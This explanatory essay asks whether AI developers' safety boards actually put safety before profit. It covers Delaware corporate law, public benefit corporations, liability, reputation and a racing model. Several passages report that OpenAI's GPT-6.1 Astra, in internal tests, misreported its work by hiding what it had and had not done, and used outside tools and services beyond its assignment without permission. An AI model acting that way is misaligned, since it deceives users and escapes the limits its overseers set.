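# AI company safety boards without outside regulation, and whether companies have put safety before profit

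## What counts as putting safety before profit?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set up safety boards, either inside the company or attached to it, to judge whether their products or research are safe enough to proceed. Some boards can only advise, while others can forbid a release. Most began as self-regulation, in which a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. People who follow these boards closely disagree about their value. In October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised to put safety decisions ahead of financial ones. A lawyer at the policy nonprofit Encode then said that the promises might matter a great deal or might "just be the words on paper" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

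Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in October, but in September its testers find that the model deceives users. The chief executive might read the test results and postpone the launch. Or the chief executive might want to launch on time, and a safety committee might forbid it. Customers would see the same delay either way. Both delays are voluntary restraint, a company's own choice to give up revenue or time for safety, whoever in the company makes it. An override happens when a safety board or written rule makes a company act against what its management or investors wanted, so only the committee's delay is an override.

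The distinction matters because a chief executive's restraint depends on who holds the job. A successor might choose differently, and so might the same person a year later with investors to satisfy. A safety board is supposed to restrain the company even then, and a delay that the chief executive wanted anyway doesn't show whether it would.

### Who runs a company

The stockholders who own a company's shares ordinarily elect its directors. The directors, acting as a board, appoint the chief executive and other senior executives, who run the business from day to day. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that the company is incorporated in the American state of Delaware, where the board makes the final decision on most matters. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. The directors therefore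 decide how to use the money that stockholders have put at risk, a principle that the lawyers' guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) treats as basic to Delaware law. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own summary, stockholders must also consent to some major transactions, and directors owe fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty and care) to the company and its stockholders.

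Stockholders can usually replace directors, and directors can replace the chief executive. A safety board's strength depends a good deal on its place in that chain. The Delaware statute allows a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, to give some of the board's powers to other people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of this.

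### What a release date is worth

AI developers sell the use of their models, which are programs trained on large amounts of data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Individuals pay for subscriptions, and businesses commonly pay by usage. According to the news report *anthropic files to go public*, Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first, and much of the growth came from businesses and developers building on Claude. The second-quarter figure works out to about $120 million a day.

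The company still earns this income when it postpones a launch, because its older models stay on sale. But it loses the extra money customers would have paid for a better model, along with any customers who leave for a rival, which they can do quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in internal safety tests, and *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that users promptly threatened to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). At that pace, a one-month delay may use up much of the time a model would have been the best on the market.

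*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus for investors, put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz also interpreted the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. If that is right, a pause in training could hurt the company more than a pause in release, because its engineers could still use a finished model that was kept off the market.

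### Kinds of safety board

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, lists five choices in designing such a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources. Companies have combined these choices in many ways, but most of the resulting boards resemble one of four types.

The weakest kind of safety board is the advisory panel. According to the business school IMD, it usually consists mostly of outside experts whom the company appoints and consults as a sounding board. The panel can persuade management, and its members can resign publicly, but management can ignore it.

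An executive committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, consists of the company's own senior staff. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on dangerous capabilities, the group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its members see test results early and understand them well. They may stop a product team but are poorly placed to stop the chief executive, who is their boss.

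A board committee has a different legal footing because its members are directors. A Delaware board may delegate almost all of its authority to such a committee, as OpenCasebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains, but it does not have to. When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, and the committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee later that year. OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices* then described an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, which together with the full board had authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's powers and membership changed while its name stayed the same, which is a reason not to judge a safety board by its name.

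A controlling nonprofit or trust may sit above the board. It can serve as a mission guardian, which is a person or body that investors don't choose and that has the power to put a company's stated mission above their returns. It exercises this power mainly by choosing directors. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the commercial company, and the SSC is now a committee of the nonprofit's board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Replacing directors is a powerful remedy, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over an imminent launch.

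### Four questions to ask of each case

Cases of restraint come from very different companies, and the same four questions can be put to all of them.

Whether a company put safety before profit depends partly on how much money or time it gave up. Withdrawing a product that hardly sold costs little, and a postponement usually costs less than a cancellation. Even a company that cancels a release may keep much of its investment. According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it gave up a launch date but kept much of what it had paid to train.

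To call a decision an override, we need to know who made it and who was overruled. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the reasons to the press, but neither Gangwar nor Jackson identifies who made the decision or anyone who opposed it. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the move in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* and added that outsiders need a way to determine how companies reach such decisions. On this evidence, OpenAI showed voluntary restraint, but it is unclear whether anyone was overruled.

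A safety measure is weaker evidence that a company put safety before profit if the company was under pressure from a law, a government threat or a lawsuit. For example, a company that recalls a product the day before a regulator would have ordered the recall has mainly avoided some embarrassment.

One test is whether the restraint lasted. A company that holds a product back for two weeks and then sells it unchanged has only delayed its sales by two weeks. Written policies need the same check, since a company can keep a strict rule for years while it has no effect on the business, then rewrite it in the month when it starts to have one. Recent cases are the hardest to judge because it is too early to know whether the restraint will last.

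### Three traps in the evidence

Safety may also be good business. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* gives the example of lobster fishers in South Australia who reduced their catch limits. More lobsters survived to breed, costs fell and profits rose, so this was not a case of putting conservation before profit. According to the same paper, other schemes look like public relations meant to soften criticism or ward off regulation.

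Both suspicions could apply to GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model hid what it had and had not done, and it used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. Paying customers do not want that either, so ordinary quality control might have stopped it. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to stir up interest among investors and the public, but gave two reasons to doubt this: many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and there were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Because motives are hard to prove, the clearest cases of putting safety before profit are those in which the company could not have expected, at the time, to earn back what it gave up.

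A second trap is that quiet vetoes leave no public trace. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. An outsider could easily have concluded that it never had. In May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. The testimony came in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, without which the public might never have learned of the two requests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, drew attention to the testimony and pointed out that it is still not known when or why the committee requested the delays.

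Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back on the requests. They were overrides if management had wanted to launch and gave way, but something milder if it already had doubts. A strong board may also seldom need to say no, because executives who expect a refusal will fix the product first or never propose the launch. The board will then have changed the company's conduct without vetoing anything, so one would see no recorded vetoes from either a useless board or a very effective one.

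Famous examples of companies putting safety first are a selected sample. Suppose that a thousand companies discover a serious danger in a profitable product and fifty withdraw it at heavy cost. Ten of the fifty recover, and business schools teach those ten. A student who knows only the ten will think that restraint is normal and pays, although only one company in twenty showed restraint and it paid for only one in five of those. Scandals mislead in the other direction, because disasters attract inquiries and journalists, while products that were quietly fixed do not. The remedy is to count examples as a share of all cases, where a full list exists. The significance of two formal requests for delay, for example, would depend on whether the SSC had reviewed five models or fifty.

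### "Without regulation" is a matter of degree

The think tank Carnegie defines self-regulation as companies designing and enforcing their own rules, which either go beyond what government requires or fill a gap where it requires nothing. A legal reference work on FindLaw describes the purest form as one in which the state does not intervene at all. No large AI developer is in that position, because each is subject to company law, can be sued, and considers what legislators may do next when making decisions.

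That last influence, the shadow of regulation, is the effect that nearby laws, or laws companies expect if their conduct does not improve, have on voluntary conduct. It can prompt real restraint, but that restraint may be temporary, because a company that acts to head off a law has less reason to continue once the threat has passed.

Governments can put pressure on companies without passing a law. In June 2026, two offices in the Trump White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving access customer by customer. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Earlier that month, Axios had reported that the president had yet to issue an order on AI that could require developers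 to share new models with the government before release. A company that agrees to a request in those circumstances is acting voluntarily only in a limited sense.

A voluntary rule can also become binding later. OpenAI voluntarily gave the SSC authority over releases in 2024. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so little changed inside the company, but state officials now backed those powers. A delay the SSC demanded before the agreements is better evidence of what a company will do voluntarily than one it demanded afterwards, but the dates of its two formal requests are not public.

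## Does company law allow directors to put safety first?

Directors who hold back a profitable model for safety reasons are using stockholders' money to protect other people. American courts have given directors a lot of freedom to do this, which makes it harder for stockholders to sue over the lost profit. Directors also have only a limited legal duty to hold back a dangerous product, so suing them for launching one is difficult too.

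### May directors give up profit?

The best-known case against directors who put other goals before profit is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Supreme Court of Michigan decided in 1919. Henry Ford controlled the carmaker, which had built up a surplus of more than $100 million. He stopped the special dividends, planned a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, saying that the company had made too much money and should share it with the public. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The judges wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and they upheld an order to pay out about $19 million. But they refused to block the new plant, because they did not consider themselves business experts.

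*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is the closest modern equivalent. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled Craigslist, a website that ran most of its classified advertisements for free. eBay owned about 28% of the company and had started a competing site. To protect Craigslist's public-service culture from eBay, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. Chancellor William Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, struck the plan down. He held that directors of a for-profit company could not justify such a measure by citing a policy that, by their own admission, did not aim to create value for stockholders. He did not order Craigslist to charge for the advertisements it ran for free.

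In both cases the men in charge had openly said that profit was not their goal. The business judgment rule means directors seldom need to say so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the rule as a bedrock doctrine under which courts do not second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. Judges have even supplied the business reason themselves. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a stockholder complained that the president of the Chicago Cubs baseball team was losing money by refusing to install lights for night games, allegedly out of concern for the neighborhood. The Illinois judges dismissed the suit, noting that a declining neighborhood might hurt attendance and the value of the ballpark.

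Delaware directors must seek to maximize the company's value for stockholders over the long term, and may consider other people only as a means to that end, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). An AI model that deceives its users could drive away business customers, attract lawsuits and provoke stricter laws, and stockholders ought to accept any of these as a reason to delay it. Since nobody can prove what a delayed launch will do to profits in ten years, a director who gives a long-run reason is rarely at legal risk.

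Directors have less freedom to put safety first when an ordinary company is for sale. The 1986 *Revlon* decision requires directors who are selling control to seek the best price reasonably available, because the stockholders will have no long-term stake in the company. A board could postpone a model for safety reasons, but it would have trouble choosing a more careful buyer who offered less. The business judgment rule protects directors from lawsuits, but stockholders who dislike a cautious board can still vote it out.

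### Must directors watch over safety?

When directors' neglect harms a company, a stockholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. People injured by the company's product may sue over their injuries, but they cannot enforce the directors' fiduciary duties.

The modern duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after federal prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to catch this. Chancellor William Allen thought the claim was weak and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try to ensure that information about lawbreaking reaches them, and that an "utter failure to attempt" this would be bad faith. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult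 theory in corporation law" to win on.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach it if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Carelessness is not enough for a breach, because the directors must know that they are failing to do their job. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in fines, but the suit against its directors failed because they had put compliance procedures in place.

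One suit that got past this barrier was *Marchand v. Barnhill*, over the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Strine (2019) set out the stockholder's allegations, which judges at that stage had to take as true. From 2009 inspectors found problems at the company's plants, including condensation dripping into cartons. The company's tests found listeria, a bacterium that can kill people, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers received the results, but the board's minutes show no discussion of them. In September 2014 the directors heard that a sanitation audit had gone well. They met again on February 19, 2015, without discussing listeria, and four days later the company began its first recall. Three people died in the outbreak. Blue Bell eventually recalled all its products, closed all its plants for a time and laid off more than a third of its workers.

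The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants and that the company had safety manuals and outside audits. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, replied that this showed only nominal compliance with the rules by managers. He wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and that the board had to try to monitor it. The court let the suit proceed without finding the directors liable or considering whether a better reporting system would have prevented the deaths.

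Boeing's directors faced the same kind of claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. They also alleged a misplaced focus on rapid production, according to JD Supra. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled that the suit could go ahead on the grounds that the board had lacked a reporting system and had ignored a warning. She referred to the board's "public crowing" about safety monitoring that it had not performed (Carrier Management, 2021). A board's public claims about safety can therefore become evidence that it knew what it should have been doing.

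The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. That was about a tenth of what Boeing had separately agreed with the Justice Department to pay, which was a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation. The suit also changed how Boeing was run, and company law in effect gave it a safety board. The company created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and split the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

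### What if there is no law to comply with?

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Stockholders sued again, and Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case. By this time the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its members had received reports of inexperienced workers and defective parts from suppliers. They also knew that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn considered these at most "yellow flags", since managers were working on the problems, and directors who make a good-faith attempt at oversight have done their duty even if it fails.

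Her ruling also drew a distinction that is important for AI. Delaware judges treat the risk of breaking the law differently from business risk, the ordinary danger that a lawful plan will go wrong. The stockholders argued that Boeing's production targets were too aggressive to meet safely. Zurn answered that they had not claimed the targets broke any law, so setting them was a business decision and the directors were presumed to have acted in good faith. She cited a 2022 decision about SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The judge in that case had noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which one might.

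A release date for an AI model resembles a production target. Suppose directors approve an October launch after reading that the model sometimes deceives its users. If no law forbids selling such a model, stockholders who sued after an accident would probably get the same answer as Boeing's stockholders did. They would have a much stronger case if the directors had known the launch was illegal, because directors breach their duty of loyalty when they seek profit by knowingly breaking the law.

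The duty has some force for AI companies, since general laws on fraud, privacy and dangerous products apply to them. Zurn also accepted that a red flag could warn of a "corporate trauma" other than a violation of law, so directors who ignored a report of imminent catastrophe might breach the duty, though that argument is largely untested. Where legislators have written few rules about AI, the duty gives directors little reason to do more than receive reports and respond to them in good faith.

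Two proposals would add to the rules directors must follow. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want legislators to amend company law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, treats AI as the latest of many technologies that companies could use to improve lives or do massive harm, and draws lessons from that history for both outside regulation and companies' own governance. The Boeing case suggests why a committee alone might not be enough. Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee was expert and busy, yet the jet left the factory without its bolts. Less than three weeks after the blowout, the Federal Aviation Administration froze the planned expansion of 737 MAX production, effectively capping it at 38 aircraft a month.

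### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013, according to the law firm Dechert (2026). A PBC's board must balance profit with other interests, so it can treat safety as an end in itself, while an ordinary board has to present safety as a route to long-run profit. Newmark's admission that he did not run Craigslist to maximize profit would have harmed him less if Craigslist had been a PBC.

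Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance competing interests but does not specify how much weight each should receive. A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflict, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Directors also owe no enforceable duty to the people the company affects, so somebody harmed by an AI model could not sue the developer's directors for striking the wrong balance.

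Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring that suit. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At a private company valued at $100 billion, stockholders would therefore need $2 billion of stock to sue, but only $2 million if the company were listed. Open Casebook notes that an ordinary Delaware company has no such minimum for derivative suits. In this respect, a PBC's directors are harder to sue.

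*Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, was the first written ruling on how these duties work in a sale of control. MPower Financing, a student lender and PBC, was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two existing lenders, whose combined stake could rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders complained that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the claim, holding that a PBC's directors have no *Revlon* duty to pursue only the highest price and that the statute protected this committee's decision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) says that such directors "can and must" balance the competing interests.

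The ruling makes a PBC's freedom to put safety first more secure, particularly during a takeover, but gives less assurance that it must do so. MPower's stockholders complained about money, as stockholders usually do, and did not challenge how the committee had weighed the other interests. The protection that let those directors accept a disappointing price would also help directors who sold a risky product, provided they were informed and had no conflict of interest.

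The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its founding documents require it. It can also stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a PBC in Nevada for about a year before it became an ordinary corporation (Gadinis, 2026).

A nonprofit is different because it has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. An attorney general has no financial stake in the outcome and can object to a profitable plan because it conflicts with the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had that kind of authority when they negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring.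 But attorneys general have many other duties, and when one forces a nonprofit to honor its mission, the restraint comes from the government rather than the company.

### Do directors use the freedom they have?

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two law professors, think directors will seldom put other people ahead of stockholders, whatever the law permits. As Fried and Reiter (2026) summarize the argument in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, investors choose the directors, and directors' pay often depends on the share price, so directors abandon promises to serve anyone else when keeping them becomes expensive.

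Bebchuk and Tallarita tested this on a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of American chief executives. Those who signed it promised to serve customers, employees and communities as well as stockholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the signers' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said the board had not approved it. A chief executive who expected the promise to change how the company was run would probably have asked the directors first.

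With Kobi Kastiel, they then studied what directors do when the law expressly lets them consider people other than stockholders. Many American states have statutes that let directors selling a company consider its employees and communities. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021) examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under such statutes. The directors bargained for higher prices for stockholders, and often for benefits for executives, but obtained very little for anyone else. This is strong evidence that permission alone changes little. It is weaker evidence about companies where investors do not choose the directors, because the argument rests partly on the incentive that this choice creates.

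The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe how even well-meaning stockholders can push a company in the same direction, a process they call amoral drift. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $110, planning to raise profits by scrapping expensive safety tests. A sole owner might refuse out of concern for anyone who might be harmed. Someone who owns one share in a million knows that selling it will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and take the extra $10. If most owners reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep their jobs may scrap the tests first. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximize share value, so the drift can happen without any bidder.

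They suggest that founders protect a company's social commitments by writing them into its charter, giving some shares extra votes or installing a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried versions of this. The *Harvard Law Review* note argues that these measures will not be enough, because the companies guarded against stockholders but not against "superstakeholders": employees and technology suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. OpenAI's nonprofit board answered to no investors when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was both an investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power, and Altman returned within days. A share sale a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, which gives some idea of how much employees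 had at stake.

The note's account of what drove those events is admittedly speculative. Employees might have been loyal to Altman or unconvinced by the board's explanation, and a single episode cannot show that drift is inevitable. It does show that directors' legal authority over a company is of limited use if the staff can leave together. The note also discusses paying employees partly in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards typically pay out after three years, while some of the harm might take much longer to appear.

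Defenders of purpose-driven companies have evidence too. In a 2014 essay, Strine supported benefit corporations as a modest reform that could change the pressures on managers, but he recognized that it depended on investors who cared about the purpose. If Hart and Zingales are right that directors misunderstand their duties, a statute that requires them to balance interests might correct the mistake. Research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, is more encouraging. The *Harvard Law Review* note reports that they have been relatively profitable and appear to resist short-term pressure. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others.

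A company can survive and make steady profits without giving up profit for safety, however. Fried and Reiter, who write mainly about the danger of mission guardians who answer to nobody, point out that the foundation behind the drugmaker Novo Nordisk has a mission closely aligned with investors' interests, while Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors. An AI developer that needs billions of dollars from investors and may have to withhold its best product faces a much sharper conflict.

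## Why would a profit-seeking company restrain itself?

Company law allows directors to delay a dangerous product but rarely requires them to, so the decision depends largely on whether a delay is profitable. It is profitable if the company saves more in expected accident losses, or gains more from a better reputation, than it loses in sales. Harm to other people affects this calculation only if the company has to bear the cost.

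Suppose an AI company can launch a model now or test it for three more months. Waiting would cost it $300 million in sales and cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would do $50 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $5 billion. On average, waiting would save the company 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is less than the lost sales, so it launches now. Waiting would save society as a whole an average of 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so society would be better off with the delay even if it also lost the full $300 million.

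The company would wait if it had to bear at least $30 billion of the harm, because 1% of $30 billion is the $300 million it would give up by waiting. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so one worth $20 billion would launch even if the courts held it liable for all the harm.

Suppose that a rival sells an equally risky model during those three months and picks up four-fifths of the customers. The first company still loses its $300 million, but if the risk depends on how many people use such models, society's gain from the delay shrinks from $500 million to about $100 million. Even an executive who cared about everyone's losses might then decide to launch. Anthropic used this argument about its own safety policy in 2026. But every company can say the same about its rivals, so all of them may launch when all would have preferred to wait.

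Without a rival, the company is $250 million short of a reason to wait. Several forces could make up the difference.

### Liability and insurance

The Ford Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank, is a real example of this calculation. Ford rushed it to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43. In *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) estimated what a company would gain by selling 1.5 million such cars early and without repairing the tanks. Earlier sales would add $12 million to $20 million in profit, and skipping the repairs would save $17 million to $35 million. Lawsuits would cost $24 million to $34 million, leaving the company $5 million to $21 million ahead, even though a federal investigation of the Pinto counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries.

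A recall would cost a further $34 million to $151 million, enough to cancel the gain. But a company designing a car doesn't know whether a recall will happen. These figures imply that the threat of a recall would deter the company only if it put the chance of one above a threshold between 4% and 62%, depending on which estimates are right. This threat, the stronger deterrent, also depended on a federal recall program, so it did not come from the market alone.

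Liability is probably a weaker restraint on AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is widely spread, delayed or hard to trace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes liability law for AI as underdeveloped and contrasts AI developers with drug makers, which face strict approval rules, lawsuits, insurers and cautious doctors.

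Insurance would give the invented company little extra reason to wait. To cover the company's $5 billion share, an insurer would need to charge at least $100 million at a 2% risk and $50 million at 1%, so waiting would save the same $50 million as it does without insurance. Insurance does make the company pay for a remote danger this year, and it gives the insurer a reason to inspect the product. If the law made the company liable for all $50 billion and required full cover, waiting would cut the premium by $500 million and the company would wait, though that restraint would come from the law. The insurer would also have to set a premium for a disaster that has never happened, and if it charged careful and careless companies the same, insurance would weaken the incentive to be careful.

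### Customers and reputation

An accident can also drive away customers. The classic study, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), estimated that a company's market value fell by twelve times the recall's direct cost, according to *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020). If investors reacted that strongly to an AI disaster, the invented company's $5 billion bill would become a $60 billion loss, and a company worth that much would wait.

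Bromiley and Marcus disputed the finding after examining 91 major car recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed. Share prices fell by 0.64% over the two days around the announcement, then rose by 1.11% about a week later. Averaged across carmakers, the initial losses were statistically significant only in 1977–78, when the regulator was recalling more cars than the industry was producing. Bromiley and Marcus acknowledged that the rebound might be an anomaly. But share prices rose in about four in ten cases, so a manager who watched recalls one at a time might not have noticed any punishment.

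Jovanovic used the twelvefold estimate in his own study and still found reputation too weak to make companies careful enough. In his model, buyers can't observe how careful a seller is, so they treat a recall as a sign of carelessness and pay less until the seller has rebuilt its record. Reputation made up about 8.3% of the value of transport-equipment companies between 1978 and 2007. To produce the right amount of care, the government would have to tax each recall at about 60% of an average company's value while subsidizing production. The result depends on a simplified market, but it suggests that even large reputational losses may leave companies too careless.

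Recalls also involve products that endanger their buyers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people, and the evidence that it damages a company's reputation is weaker still. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could have come from damage to their reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this and found the same in newer data.

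An AI model can harm the customers who pay for it, for example by deceiving them, or it can harm other people, for example by helping a stranger fake intimate images of someone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes harm to customers, using a model in which a developer sells AI to competing businesses. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency suffers, so it will pay more for a safer model. This gives the developer a reason to invest in safety even if nobody can sue it. But the agency keeps part of the benefit, so the developer may invest too little. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, where customers' own losses would be a much smaller share of the harm.

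### Staff and legislators

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and some care a great deal about safety. The invented company would wait if launching early would drive away staff whose loss would cost it more than $250 million. In 2024 several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). OpenAI kept releasing models. Threats to leave can also work against restraint, as when OpenAI staff threatened to quit after the directors fired Sam Altman.

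A company may also restrain itself to forestall a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that campaigning for regulation takes the public time and money. Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $100 million to a town and campaigning for it would cost $40 million, so the residents have good reason to campaign. If local factories voluntarily make cuts worth $65 million to the town, the law would add only $35 million, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The residents get cleaner air, and the factories avoid the further cuts the law would have required.

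Maxwell and colleagues found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups increased, which they took as a sign that regulation was more likely. This supports the theory that companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation, though growing membership might also mean that more customers and employees cared about pollution. If the theory is right, companies will do just enough to make a campaign for regulation unattractive.

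Preventing a law also takes a group effort, and because the law would bind every company, each would prefer that its rivals make the sacrifices. Nuclear operators had an unusually strong shared interest, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem of rivals mathematically. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

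A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The team also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cut costs it ε/*n*. Teams go on cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, at:

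*s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When μ (how much skill matters relative to cutting corners) and *e* (the enmity between teams) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, both take full precautions. Lower enmity therefore reduces the danger a great deal, and so does a higher μ.

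Knowing more about one another makes the teams less safe. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader whose safety level exceeded its lead could lose to a second team that took no precautions. Close races are therefore the most dangerous, and the chance of disaster with two teams rises from 50% to 67%.

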